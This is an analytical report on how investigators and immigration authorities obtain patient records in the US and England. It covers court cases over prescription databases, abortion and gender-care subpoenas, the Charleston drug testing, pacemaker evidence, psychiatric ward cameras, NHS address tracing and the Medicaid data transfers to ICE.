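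The best-known complaint appeared in a 2021 Wired article by Maia Szalavitz. A hospital refused to give opioids to a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the womb lining, and her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient. She eventually traced the problem to her dogs' prescriptions, which the database listed under her name. The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva argued in *Dosing Discrimination* (2022) that the scores also penalise people with complicated illnesses, who see several specialists for good reasons, and that the Food and Drug Administration should regulate the software as a medical device.

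One case of mistaken identity is weak evidence of how often the scores mislead doctors, and outsiders can't easily measure this because the company doesn't publish its full formula. But the case shows function creep in the opposite direction from the rest. Signs that investigators look for, such as several doctors, several pharmacies and cash payments, now influence medical care, and a patient can lose treatment without any police officer seeing their file.

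### The reproductive health rule and Purl v. HHS

After the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, many states banned it. In April 2024, HHS amended HIPAA to try to stop prosecutors from using medical records to enforce the bans.

- Doctors, hospitals and insurers could not disclose records for an investigation into someone merely for seeking, providing or helping with reproductive care that was lawful where it took place.
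- A provider asked about care that someone else had given had to presume it lawful, unless it knew otherwise or the requester supplied strong evidence.
- Police, lawyers and others who asked for records that might concern reproductive care had to sign a statement that they did not want them for a forbidden purpose.

The rule mainly protected women who travelled to another state for an abortion, and the clinics that treated them. It did not protect a woman who had an illegal abortion in her own state.

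Carmen Purl, a doctor who runs a clinic in Dumas, Texas, sued in October 2024, arguing that the rule interfered with her duty to report child abuse. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk first blocked it for her alone. On 18 June 2025 he vacated most of it nationwide, less than six months after providers had to start complying. He held that the rule unlawfully limited state laws on public health and child abuse reporting, which Congress had told HHS to leave alone. He also held that Congress had never clearly authorised the department to give special protection to one politically contested kind of care. HHS, by then under the Trump administration, did not appeal.

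Congress itself wrote Part 2's ban on using records against patients, so a court could not have struck it down for the same reason. The reproductive rule rested on HHS's general power to write privacy regulations, so it needed a court willing to uphold it and a government willing to defend it.

Since the ruling, abortion records have had only HIPAA's ordinary protection. More than a dozen states have added shield laws that restrict cooperation with other states' abortion investigations. These laws can work against a Texas prosecutor, who generally needs a court in the clinic's state to enforce a subpoena there. The Oregon and New Hampshire cases make it doubtful that they would stop a federal agency with its own subpoena power.

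### Subpoenas for gender care records

The Justice Department announced in July 2025 that it had sent more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics that provided minors with gender care such as puberty blockers and hormones. It said it was investigating health care fraud and false statements. It used a power created by HIPAA, the 1996 Act that also led to the Privacy Rule. The Act lets the Attorney General issue administrative subpoenas when investigating federal health care offences.

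The subpoenas asked for more than billing records. The one to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia sought the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and addresses of young patients who had received the drugs. QueerDoc, a telehealth practice in Washington state, received a demand for 15 categories of records, including staff files and patients' medical records, according to a summary by the journalist Ben Ryan (2026). The government's theory was that the practice's web pages promoted drugs for unapproved uses, which can break federal law on drug labelling.

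The first judges mostly ruled against the government. In September 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts quashed the subpoena to Boston Children's Hospital, finding that its real purpose was to end the care. The next month a judge in Seattle quashed the subpoena to QueerDoc on similar grounds. In November a judge in Philadelphia let the investigation continue but struck out the demands that would have identified patients. Families of patients at Children's Hospital Los Angeles also went to court, and in January 2026 the Justice Department agreed to drop its demand for identifying details.

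The Ninth Circuit revived the Justice Department's subpoena to QueerDoc on 14 August 2026 (Scarcella, *US appeals court revives Justice Department subpoena to gender-affirming care provider*, Reuters, 2026). Judge Carlos Bea wrote that ending gender care is "not in and of itself an 'improper' policy objective" (*Appeals court allows Trump DOJ investigation of transgender telehealth provider to resume*, The Advocate, 2026). The administration's stated opposition to the care was therefore not a reason to quash the subpoena (*Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena of gender-affirming care*, ABC News, 2026). Judge Paez dissented, citing "a mountain of evidence" that the department had used the threat of prosecution to make providers stop offering the care. He thought the majority had reduced judicial review to a formality. According to Ryan, the trial judge still had to decide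 whether particular demands, including the one for patient records, were too broad.

Two weeks later the Second Circuit, in New York, refused to lift an order barring federal prosecutors from obtaining sensitive information about young people who had received gender care in the city. The Advocate's *Trans kids’ medical records remain private after Trump DOJ loses again* (2026) links the case to NYU Langone, a large hospital system. Neither decision establishes that patients' names are safe from disclosure, and the two don't directly conflict, because the Ninth Circuit ruled on the government's motives and the Second Circuit on whether an existing order should stay in force.

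The Philadelphia judge's approach looks the soundest. Prosecutors may have good reason to examine how a clinic advertises drugs or codes its bills, and courts are poorly placed to judge an administration's motives. But investigators rarely need a child's name and address to read an advertisement, and they could start a billing inquiry using records with the names removed. A court can limit access on those grounds to protect patients, without deciding whether the investigation is a pretext.

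Paez's concern would remain, though, because a subpoena can affect care even if the government never receives any records. Several hospitals closed or cut back their programmes for transgender minors in 2025. They also faced threats to their federal funding, so it is hard to say how much the subpoenas contributed.

### Which protections held, and why

Part 2 has been the most reliable of these regimes, mainly because of its text. Federal subpoena power overrode the laws of Oregon and New Hampshire, but it doesn't override Part 2, which is federal law. Part 2's ban on using a record against the patient still applies after a hospital or insurer passes the record on. The protection also depends less on clinic staff refusing police requests, because a detective who is handed a file still may not use it to charge the patient or get a warrant.

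Under HIPAA's general rules, protection depends much more on the provider's willingness to refuse. A hospital that complies with a subpoena for gender care records has usually done nothing illegal, and no judge will review the demand unless the hospital or a patient contests it. Boston Children's Hospital and QueerDoc both contested theirs, and the courts reached different decisions on much the same argument. New Hampshire's officials were as determined as any hospital and had a clear state law behind them, but they needed a federal law to refuse.

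Under Part 2, investigators must report to HHS each year on records they obtained by mistake while investigating programmes. The rules require no such report on court orders to use records against patients, so nobody outside the courts can say how often judges find a crime serious enough to open a patient's file.

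## Hospital drug tests, implants and ward cameras

Investigators sought drug treatment, prescription and gender care records that clinics and pharmacies had already collected for their own work. But from 1989, police and prosecutors in Charleston, South Carolina, helped a public hospital decide which pregnant women to test for cocaine and how to preserve the results as evidence. Data from medical devices can also incriminate a patient, and in 2016 police in Ohio got a warrant for the data in a man's heart implant. In England, many psychiatric wards now have cameras in patients' bedrooms, and the dispute over them is mainly about consent.

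### How the Charleston tests became police evidence

The Medical University of South Carolina (MUSC) ran a public hospital whose patients were largely poor and Black. *Understanding the Public Health Policies* (2017), a law review article, describes how the hospital began testing pregnant patients for cocaine. One patient's placenta had separated from the wall of her womb, and the usual causes, high blood pressure and injury, didn't explain it. Nurse Shirley Brown and her colleagues had read articles linking the condition to cocaine, so Brown tested the woman's urine and found traces of the drug. The hospital then began testing other pregnant patients, and three of the first four tested positive. By autumn 1989 it had 119 more positive results.

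At first the tests served a medical purpose, and staff referred women who tested positive to the county's drug treatment service, but cocaine use did not fall. In August 1989 Brown heard on the news that police in Greenville, another city in the state, were arresting pregnant cocaine users for child abuse. She told the hospital's lawyer, who wrote to Charleston's chief prosecutor, Charles Condon, offering to help. Condon convened a task force of hospital staff, police and social services, which produced a 12-page document called Policy M-7. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) sets out the policy's terms.

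1. Staff tested a woman's urine if she met any of nine criteria. Some were complications, such as a separated placenta, fetal death or unexplained early labour. Others were a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and late, incomplete or no prenatal care.
2. Staff kept a chain of custody, a record of everyone who handled the sample, presumably so that prosecutors could use the result in court.
3. If a pregnant woman tested positive, the hospital referred her to treatment. Police arrested her if she tested positive again or missed a counselling appointment.
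4. If she tested positive after labour, police arrested her promptly.
5. The charge depended on the stage of pregnancy. Up to 27 weeks it was possession. From 28 weeks it was possession and distribution to a person under 18, meaning the fetus. A positive test at delivery added child neglect.

In the first months, police arrested women after a single positive test, regardless of what the policy said about second chances. In 1990 the prosecutor's office had the policy changed so that women who tested positive in labour could also avoid arrest by accepting treatment. Apart from drug treatment for the mothers, the policy did not change the women's prenatal care or prescribe special care for their babies.

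Justice Antonin Scalia, who thought the programme lawful, noted that 253 women had tested positive, police had arrested 30 of them and prosecutors had pursued two. He did not say how many women the hospital had tested. The ACLU, which backed the women in court, wrote in *Policing Pregnancy* that 29 of the 30 were African American, although the hospital's records indicated that its Black and white maternity patients used illegal drugs at equal rates.

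The choice of drug accounts for some of this. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit noted that 90% of the maternity patients who tested positive for cocaine were African American, compared with 68% of those who tested positive for any drug. The court found the gap large enough to suggest discrimination, but accepted the hospital's explanation that cocaine use seemed to be rising and that tracking and reporting users of every drug would cost too much. Judge Catherine Blake, dissenting, pointed out that the same urine tests already detected other illegal drugs. Condon and his successor tried but failed to persuade other local hospitals to adopt similar policies, so patients elsewhere in the city did not face the same threat.

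### The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Ferguson*

Ten of the women sued in 1993. A jury found that they had consented to the tests. The appeals court upheld the outcome under the "special needs" doctrine instead, which lets officials search people without a warrant or individual suspicion when the search serves a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement. Courts had used it to allow drug tests of school athletes and of railway workers after accidents. In March 2001 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the doctrine did not cover Charleston's policy.

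Justice Stevens, who had also written *Whalen v. Roe*, began by noting that the Fourth Amendment bound MUSC's staff because it was a state hospital. In the earlier drug-testing cases, someone who failed a test might lose a promotion or a place on a team, but the results did not go to the police. In Charleston, police and prosecutors decided who received the results, read Brown's files on the women and attended the treatment team's meetings.

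The defendants answered that their aim was to protect mothers and babies. Stevens accepted that this might have been the ultimate goal, but held that the immediate objective was to gather evidence for the police. He reasoned that all police work serves some wider good, so a court that looked only at ultimate goals could excuse almost any search. He added that hospital staff may have a duty to report signs of a crime they come across during ordinary care, but if they collect evidence from patients "for the specific purpose of incriminating those patients", they must first make sure that the patients know their rights.

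Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result but not with the distinction between immediate and ultimate goals. Nearly every search has the immediate purpose of finding evidence, he wrote, and the Court's earlier cases had all been decided on the ultimate goal. He agreed with the result because police had helped to design the programme and it relied on arrests. He warned that a harsher system might replace one that gave women second and third chances.

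Scalia argued in dissent that the only possible search was the taking of the urine, which the women had handed over willingly, and that the Constitution does not protect people whose confidants go to the police. Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice Thomas did not join that part, but they did join the dissent's best argument, that the special needs doctrine applied. Doctors had started the tests for medical reasons months before the police were involved, and those reasons remained. Stevens replied that under Policy M-7 the threat of arrest had become the means of getting women into treatment, as the defendants acknowledged. Scalia also cited the low number of arrests as evidence of good intentions, but this is weaker, because few arrests would be needed if the threat worked.

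### Consent, newborns and fear of arrest

The Supreme Court sent the case back to decide whether the women had consented. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2002), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held that no rational jury could have found that they had. The hospital's standard forms let doctors test for drugs if they thought it medically advisable, and gave patients no hint that the police were involved.

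The court excluded Ellen Knight from this ruling because police had arrested her over her newborn's urine test, not her own. The judges held that a mother has no reasonable expectation of privacy in her baby's bodily fluids. As with the New Jersey blood spot, a child's sample could incriminate a parent.

*Ferguson* also largely does not apply to private hospitals that act on their own initiative, and the Supreme Court did not question laws that require doctors to report suspected child abuse. A hospital that tests a mother or baby for medical reasons may still have to report what it finds.

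The 2002 ruling contains unusually direct evidence of a chilling effect. Condon had recorded a television advertisement warning that pregnant women who used cocaine could face arrest. Theresa Joseph saw it in 1991, while she was pregnant and using cocaine and heroin, and avoided prenatal care because she was afraid of arrest. Another plaintiff, Patricia Williams, asked to transfer to MUSC because she had heard that it helped pregnant women with drug problems. Police arrested her two days after she gave birth.

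The ACLU reports that elsewhere in the state, after publicity about Cornelia Whitner, who received an eight-year sentence when her newborn tested positive for cocaine, one treatment clinic in Columbia admitted 80% fewer pregnant women than a year earlier, and another admitted 54% fewer. Without the numbers of women, it is hard to tell how much of this was chance.

MUSC had dropped the Charleston programme by October 1994, before the Supreme Court's ruling. It did so after federal civil rights officials began investigating whether the programme violated the rights of Black patients.

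### Ross Compton's heart implant

In September 2016 a fire caused nearly $400,000 of damage to Ross Compton's house in Middletown, Ohio. Compton, 59, had an artificial heart implant with an external pump, which news reports usually call a pacemaker. He told police that he woke to find the house on fire, packed a suitcase and some bags, broke his bedroom window with a cane, threw the luggage out and carried it to his car.

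Detectives thought this did not fit the evidence at the scene. According to the Dayton Daily News' *Judge*, they obtained a warrant for all the electronic data stored in the device, including Compton's heart rate and rhythms and the demand on the pacer before, during and after the fire. They collected the data at a hospital on 14 October. In a motion quoted in the Journal-News' *Defense wants Middletown man's pacemaker evidence tossed in arson case*, his lawyer said police had detained Compton there for over four hours, taken his phone and refused to let him contact a lawyer.

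A cardiologist who reviewed the implant data concluded that Compton's medical conditions made it "highly improbable" that he could have packed and moved so much in the time he described. This was an opinion about his physical capacity, and the implant could not record whether he was carrying a suitcase. His ordinary medical records might have supported much the same opinion, so it is unclear how much the data added.

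In January 2017 Compton was charged with aggravated arson and insurance fraud. His lawyer asked Judge Charles Pater to exclude the data, arguing that the state should not use the record of a person's illness to incriminate them. Prosecutors replied that police can already seize medical records and blood samples. Pater refused on 11 July 2017. He said he would much rather keep some other information about his body private than his heartbeat, and added, "It is just not that big of a deal." Three days later, a judge in a separate civil case ruled that Compton's insurer did not have to pay for the damage, Insurance Journal (2017) reported.

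New defence lawyers tried again in 2018. The Journal-News' *Is using pacemaker data 'stealing personal information'?* reports their argument that doctor-patient privilege covered the data because hospital technicians had collected it for a doctor's use. Prosecutors compared the implant to a phone, which police can search with a warrant even if its owner objects. Pater refused again. Compton appealed but died at 62 before the appeals court ruled, according to the Journal-News' *Prosecutor*. The cardiologist's conclusion therefore never reached a jury, and no higher court reviewed Pater's reasoning.

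The comparison with a phone is only partly convincing. A phone's owner can switch it off or leave it at home, but Compton could not do that with a device that supported his heart. However, the police had a warrant and were investigating a particular suspect and fire, whereas nobody in Charleston obtained a warrant before testing the women. One search like this is not function creep in Koops's sense, but it could become so if detectives began to use implants routinely as evidence. Pater's reasoning would apply equally well to an insulin pump, so it would do little to discourage them.

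### Cameras in psychiatric bedrooms

Oxevision is a monitoring system for psychiatric wards made by Oxehealth, a company that grew out of Oxford University. Both the company and the product took the name LIO in August 2025.

1. An infrared-sensitive camera in the bedroom films the patient, even in the dark.
2. Software estimates the patient's pulse from tiny changes in the light that the skin reflects, and breathing from the movement of the chest.
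3. Staff can take these readings without entering the room, and the system alerts them to possible incidents.
4. Staff can also view short video clips to see how a patient is moving. Depending on the system, these are clear or blurred, according to the Care Quality Commission's *Vision based monitoring systems*, guidance from England's health regulator.

How long hospitals keep the clips affects whether anyone can obtain them later. NHS England, which oversees the health service, requires hospitals to explain to patients how they store the data but sets no retention period. A clear clip can identify the patient and anyone else in the room. Newer systems use radar and display only a stick figure or a dot, which would show a detective that someone had moved but not who it was.

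Supporters of the cameras argue that patients on these wards are at higher risk of accidents, self-harm and assault, and that staff can check someone's breathing at night without waking them. *Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards* (Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler, 2022), national guidance from a forum of nursing directors, described the systems as tools that support patient safety. But a systematic review requested by NHS England found that current evidence did not support using surveillance technologies to improve safety or care, or to reduce costs.

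Patients and campaigners object mainly to the lack of consent. Stop Oxevision's *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings* describes hospitals putting the cameras in every bedroom on a ward and calls this blanket 24-hour surveillance without ongoing consent or individual risk assessments. *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* reports that some patients slept in a bathroom or corridor instead of their bedrooms. Constant observation may be especially distressing for people with paranoia or a history of abuse, and patients detained under mental health law are not free to leave.

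### NHS England's 2025 guidance

NHS England published *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* on 7 February 2025, although hospitals in England had used such systems widely since at least 2018. Under the guidance, staff should always seek consent from patients who are able to decide, and must never apply the technology to a whole ward by default. If a patient can't decide, staff should seek consent from someone with legal authority to give it, or follow the formal process for deciding the patient's best interests. If the patient regains the ability to decide, staff must ask for their consent. The care plan should record why staff are using the system, how they will use the data and how the patient can withdraw consent. Hospitals should not use the technology to make up for low staffing.

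The guidance also tries to limit function creep. Hospitals must define the intended use before they buy a system, and repeat their assessments before extending it to another type of ward. They should use personal data only for the patient's own care, unless the patient consents or another lawful basis applies, such as "for the purposes of law enforcement or by order of a court". Like the GDPR's purpose limitation, this rule would not stop a detective with legal authority from obtaining footage. The guidance also does not require a hospital to repeat its assessments before handing footage over.

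The National Survivor User Network (NSUN), which represents people who have used mental health services, called the guidance a weak appeal that hospitals were not obliged to follow. In an update to its *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023), the charity Rethink Mental Illness said hospitals should pause Oxevision until they could show that they were following the principles. In October 2025 the NHS trust that runs mental health services in Essex acknowledged "the possibility" that staff there and at other trusts were misusing the system. NSUN said that half of the trusts providing mental health care in England were using it, and called on all those using it to suspend it.

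### Documented uses and feared ones

The misuse campaigners describe is by hospitals. A tool for checking on patients at risk can become a way of watching everyone on a ward, which is function creep even if no footage leaves the building. Police use of the footage is a separate concern, and the guidance shows only that it is allowed. Patients would sometimes want the police to use it, since a clip might prove that a member of staff had assaulted someone whom investigators would otherwise not believe.

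Hospitals have many other systems that could interest the police or immigration officers, including security cameras, number-plate readers in car parks, staff badges that log movements, wearable monitors and AI software that transcribes consultations. Plate readers don't record medical information, but a car's regular visits to a cancer or maternity clinic reveal a good deal about its driver. Police in Australia and Germany have used data from check-in apps, which is a good reason to take this risk seriously. But the Charleston and Ohio cases involved a urine test and one man's implant, so they don't show how often officers use networks of hospital sensors.

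## Patient addresses for immigration enforcement in England and the United States

Patients give a hospital or insurer their address so it can reach them, and immigration officers can use the same address to find and detain them. In England, the Home Office, the interior ministry, obtained thousands of addresses from the health service before MPs pushed it to stop most of its requests in 2018. In the United States, federal agencies had promised since at least 2013 not to use health coverage data for immigration enforcement. In June 2025 they broke that promise by transferring data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A judge limited the transfers, but officials then sent millions of records, including many that his order protected, and copies turned up after the government had promised to delete them.

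### How NHS Digital traced people for the Home Office

NHS Digital ran the health service's national databases in England. One of them held the name, date of birth and address of nearly everyone registered with a family doctor. In January 2017 a memorandum of understanding between NHS Digital, the Home Office and the Department of Health set out how NHS Digital would search that database for immigration officers.

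1. The Home Office sent the details of someone it suspected of an immigration offence and had lost contact with, such as a person who had overstayed a visa.
2. NHS Digital looked for that person in the register.
3. If it found a match, it returned the most recent address and a few other details, but no clinical information.

The searches began years before the memorandum. In the first 11 months of 2016 the Home Office made 8,127 requests, and NHS Digital traced 5,854 people, or about 72%.

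The legal basis was broad, because the Health and Social Care Act 2012 lets the body that holds the data disclose them in connection with a criminal investigation, and overstaying a visa is a criminal offence. The health service's own confidentiality code was stricter and normally let staff break a patient's confidence only over a serious crime.

The House of Commons Health Committee relied on that difference when it examined the memorandum in early 2018. In January its chair, Sarah Wollaston, a former family doctor, asked NHS Digital to suspend the arrangement. Ministers refused, arguing that people who use a taxpayer-funded service could not expect it to withhold their addresses from other government departments, because such data lay at the "lower end of the privacy spectrum". In its April report the committee called again for a suspension. It accepted public health officials' concern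 that migrants with infectious diseases might avoid doctors, and criticised NHS Digital's leaders for failing to stand up for patients or keep enough distance from the government.

For these patients, the address was the most dangerous part of the record because an officer needs it to detain someone. Ministers were still right that most people would rather reveal their address than their diagnosis.

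### The 2018 retreat and the present rule

The government backed down on 9 May 2018. Wollaston had proposed an amendment to a data protection bill to restrict the sharing, and the home secretary had just lost her job over the Windrush scandal, in which officials had wrongly treated long-settled Commonwealth migrants as illegal immigrants. Margot James, a minister, told MPs that the Home Office would no longer search health records for overstayers and illegal entrants. It would ask only about people it was considering deporting for a serious crime, meaning one that carried at least 12 months in prison. The government scrapped the memorandum that November, while a charity, the Migrants' Rights Network, was challenging it in court.

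The rule James announced covers people under investigation for a serious crime as well as those convicted of one. It is a ministerial undertaking, not a statutory bar. The 2012 Act still permits disclosure for criminal investigations, so a later government could lower the threshold without asking Parliament. NHS England, which absorbed NHS Digital in 2023, now holds the register.

Hospitals may also report an overseas patient's unpaid bill of £500 or more directly to the Home Office, which can refuse the person's next visa application because of the debt.

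### Palantir and the NHS Federated Data Platform

In November 2023 NHS England awarded a group led by Palantir, an American data analytics company, a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to build the Federated Data Platform. The software brings together a hospital's records on waiting lists, operating theatres, beds and discharges. Supporters argue that it helps hospitals schedule more operations and send patients home sooner.

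Opponents, including the British Medical Association, object mainly to the supplier, Palantir, which also works for American intelligence agencies and for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants. They also complain that NHS England blacked out much of the published contract and that patients cannot opt out. NHS England answers that Palantir may process data only on NHS England's instructions and not for its own purposes, and that each hospital controls its own part of the platform.

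There is no public evidence that data from the platform have reached the Home Office. NHS England's answer addresses the fear that Palantir might take the records for its own use, but not the possibility that a future government might instruct the health service to open them. Software that makes records from many hospitals easy to search would make such an instruction easier to carry out, regardless of who supplied the software.

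### What a Medicaid file holds

States run Medicaid, and the federal government pays much of the cost. To administer the programme, states must send patient data to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of HHS, the federal health department. CMS stores the data in a database called T-MSIS. According to *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026), an analysis by the American health policy research group KFF, the data include each person's age, sex, race, ethnicity and eligibility, and a claim for every service the programme covered. The database also holds names, addresses, phone numbers and Social Security numbers. The states that later sued said it covered more than 78 million people.

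Immigrants without legal status cannot enrol in Medicaid. But if they are otherwise eligible, the programme may pay a hospital for treating them in an emergency, including for childbirth, and the state reports the payment to CMS. A woman who has never applied for any benefit can therefore appear in the database because she gave birth. Some states also use their own money to insure people regardless of immigration status, and they do not have to report on those programmes. States are not allowed to demand the immigration status of an applicant's relatives who are not applying themselves.

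In October 2013, when the government was urging people to sign up for insurance under the Affordable Care Act, ICE said in a memo that it would not use information from applications for health coverage to enforce immigration law. The government's insurance website gave applicants the same assurance, and CMS promised to use personal information only to run its health programmes.

### The June 2025 transfer and the July agreement

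In June 2025 CMS gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, the names, addresses and immigration status of Medicaid patients. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reported that the data came from California, Illinois, Washington state and the District of Columbia, all of which insured some immigrants at their own expense. It estimated that about 1.6 million people were affected in California alone. *Medicaid Data Sharing with ICE* (2026), from Harvard's Center for Health Law and Policy Innovation, summarises a narrower account that ICE gave later. ICE said it sent CMS a list of people, received data about them and loaded the data into its enforcement systems.

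On 9 July the agencies signed an agreement that went much further, letting selected ICE employees log in to T-MSIS for renewable two-month periods. It named ten kinds of data, including race and ethnicity, and also mentioned bank account numbers, email addresses and IP addresses. Its stated purpose was to identify and locate "aliens", the legal term for anyone who is not a US national, including those in the country lawfully. But as KFF points out, it did not limit ICE's access to the records of non-citizens. The text became public only in January 2026, after the government released it in a lawsuit.

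By then the change had the features of function creep. Officials had started using a database for paying medical bills for immigration enforcement without announcing it, and they included people who had provided their details under the old promise.

### The August 2025 injunction

Twenty states, led by California, sued on 1 July 2025 in *California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction on 12 August. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) found that CMS appeared to have given ICE "unfettered access" to all information about every Medicaid patient in the country, including citizens.

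He did not find the sharing itself illegal. Several federal statutes appeared to permit agencies to give such data to DHS, and some appeared to require it. In a footnote, he doubted whether CMS could have kept its old promise if DHS had objected.

The agencies lost because they had not explained the change. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, an agency that reverses a policy must give reasons, and must give fuller ones if people have come to rely on the old policy, as states, doctors and patients had for years. Chhabria called the change a "bolt-from-the-blue reversal" and saw no sign that the agencies had weighed the harm to Medicaid, considered giving ICE only the addresses of people in the country illegally, or warned anyone.

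The injunction barred HHS from sharing, and DHS from using, the 20 states' data for immigration enforcement, including data DHS already had. It would lapse 14 days after the agencies made a proper decision. Chhabria noted that the states could probably have asked him to suspend the policy everywhere, but they had asked only about their own data. The order did not protect residents of the District of Columbia, which was not a plaintiff, although their records had been in the June transfer. Kentucky's governor and Wisconsin joined the case in the following weeks, bringing the number of states to 22.

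### The December 2025 order

As the judge had asked, ICE formally withdrew its 2013 policy in October, and CMS published a notice on 25 November that it would share data. The states asked for a new injunction, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted only in part on 29 December.

Chhabria now held that federal law clearly authorised the core of the policy. One statute provides that information in any agency's records about the identity and location of aliens "shall be made available" to DHS on request. The states cited four laws against the policy, but he found that none of them blocked the sharing of basic details. HIPAA's rules do not stop disclosures to law enforcement. The Privacy Act has a similar exception and protects only citizens and permanent residents. The Affordable Care Act's confidentiality rule covered insurance marketplaces, not Medicaid,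 and the Social Security Act allowed disclosures that other federal laws provided for.

He was less impressed by the agencies' explanations. ICE had reasoned that reliance on the old promise by people in the country unlawfully deserved "little to no weight". He wrote that the documents were "hardly masterpieces" but that the law required him to defer to them.

While the case continued, CMS could therefore give ICE six details about people from the 22 states who were not lawfully residing in the country:

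- citizenship
- immigration status
- address
- phone number
- date of birth
- Medicaid ID number.

Everything else remained off limits, including medical information and any data about citizens or lawful permanent residents. The agencies' policies were "totally unclear" about whether ICE could obtain such data. Government lawyers told Chhabria at a hearing on 9 December that the policy covered only people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, but later wrote that it did not rule out data on citizens.

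The order contained one more safeguard. If CMS could not separate the permitted details from protected ones, it could not share them at all.

The decision gave both sides something to welcome. Montoya-Galvez's *ICE can access some Medicaid information for deportation efforts after court ruling* (2025) described it as a partial legal victory for the administration. Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025) reported that California's attorney general was disappointed about the addresses but "gratified" that the judge had protected health data and lawful residents. No court order limited what ICE could get in the 28 states that had not sued.

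In effect, the August injunction gave the states a delay of four and a half months. It also forced the agencies to announce and defend their decision, which most of the officials in earlier cases did not have to do. But the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency only to give reasons for breaking a promise, so most of the protection for addresses ended once ICE and CMS had given passable ones.

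### Why the permitted records are hard to isolate

KFF doubted that CMS could obey the December order, because T-MSIS has no field for people who are in the country unlawfully. The version of the database available to researchers records each person's immigration status as one of four groups.

| Group in T-MSIS | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| Citizens and nationals | People whose data the order protects |
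| "Qualified" non-citizens | Lawful immigrants who may be eligible for Medicaid, such as permanent residents |
| Lawfully present children and pregnant people | Lawful immigrants whom some states cover without the usual wait |
| Eligible for emergency payments only | Undocumented immigrants, but also permanent residents in their first five years and other lawful immigrants |

The last group includes all undocumented immigrants, but also many people who live in the country legally. Sending ICE data on the whole group would breach the order. Sending nothing would comply, and the clause on inseparable data seems to require it.

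The records are also old. Researchers receive data almost two years out of date, and in that time someone may have gained legal status or moved house. KFF expects the emergency-only group to include more lawful immigrants from October 2026, when a 2025 federal law removes refugees, people granted asylum and some others from full Medicaid.

KFF acknowledged that CMS probably has more recent data than researchers do, and may have more detailed data. ICE could also avoid relying on T-MSIS for immigration status by sending CMS a list of people whom immigration judges had ordered to leave and asking only for their addresses, roughly as the Home Office did with NHS Digital. But CMS's actions in January 2026 suggest that KFF's doubts were justified.

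### ELITE

In the same month, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed that ICE was using Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE), an app Palantir built for the agency, to make arrests using people's addresses.

1. It gathers addresses and other details from several sources, among them HHS.
2. It shows potential targets for deportation on a map.
3. An officer who selects a person sees a dossier on them.
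4. The dossier includes a "confidence score" for how likely the address is to be current.

404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* confirmed that the score draws on data from HHS and other agencies. A recent medical bill would be useful for the score because people tend to give hospitals an address where they can be reached.

DHS describes ELITE's use of AI more modestly. The tool's entry in the department's AI inventory, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, dates its launch to 7 June 2025, the month in which CMS sent its first Medicaid data. Large language models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants in a standard form, and officers check the results. DHS first presumed that the system was "high-impact", a label for AI that significantly affects people's rights or safety, but then decided that it was not, because it only produces address data and officers make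 the decisions. This assessment covers the step that reads documents and does not mention Medicaid. The map and the score deserve at least as much scrutiny, because they help officers decide whose door to knock on. FedScoop, a government technology news site, noted that Palantir had not appeared in the department's inventory before.

The dispute over how ICE uses the map is sharper. In a letter of 6 March 2026, Palantir (2026) wrote that ELITE finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges, and is not for finding areas where many potential detainees live. It added that the law and formal agreements govern any data that HHS shares, and that its software keeps a permanent log of every action. EFF, a digital rights group, replied by citing sworn testimony in an Oregon case that agents used ELITE to decide where to carry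 out sweeps, with Medicaid data among its sources. It also quoted the user guide's instruction to turn off filters in order to "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset".

The testimony and the guide are better evidence of what ICE officers can do with ELITE than Palantir's description of its purpose, but they do not show how often officers use it for sweeps. Palantir's logs could show this, but ICE controls them. Palantir also has a financial interest in its relationship with ICE. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has a separate $30 million contract, running through 2027, to build ICE a platform for tracking immigrants.

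### The over-sharing of January 2026

Chhabria's earlier, stricter injunction stayed in force until 5 January 2026. On 7 January CMS sent ICE a file with data on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.

The states did not know this and spent more than two months trying to find out what ICE had received. The State of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) reproduces the emails.

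- On 6 February, federal lawyers wrote that they believed they were complying, but that having a green card or a visa was "not completely determinative" of whether someone was in the country legally.
- On 20 February, they wrote that ICE had based its requests on its own list of deportation cases and was still working out the "edge cases". They said that no officer's system contained the data and that they had asked ICE to quarantine them.
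- On 13 March, they wrote that ICE could filter the data to find people with final deportation orders and use only those records.
- Shortly before the states went back to court on 26 March, they promised that ICE would delete everything it had received since the December order. They also disclosed that CMS had sent data on people whom T-MSIS listed as non-citizens.

A file of everyone listed as a non-citizen is very different from one based on ICE's own cases, and it was bound to include lawful residents. ICE's offer to filter the records was also flawed, because ICE would have received them all and separated them afterwards, while the December order required CMS to separate them before sending them.

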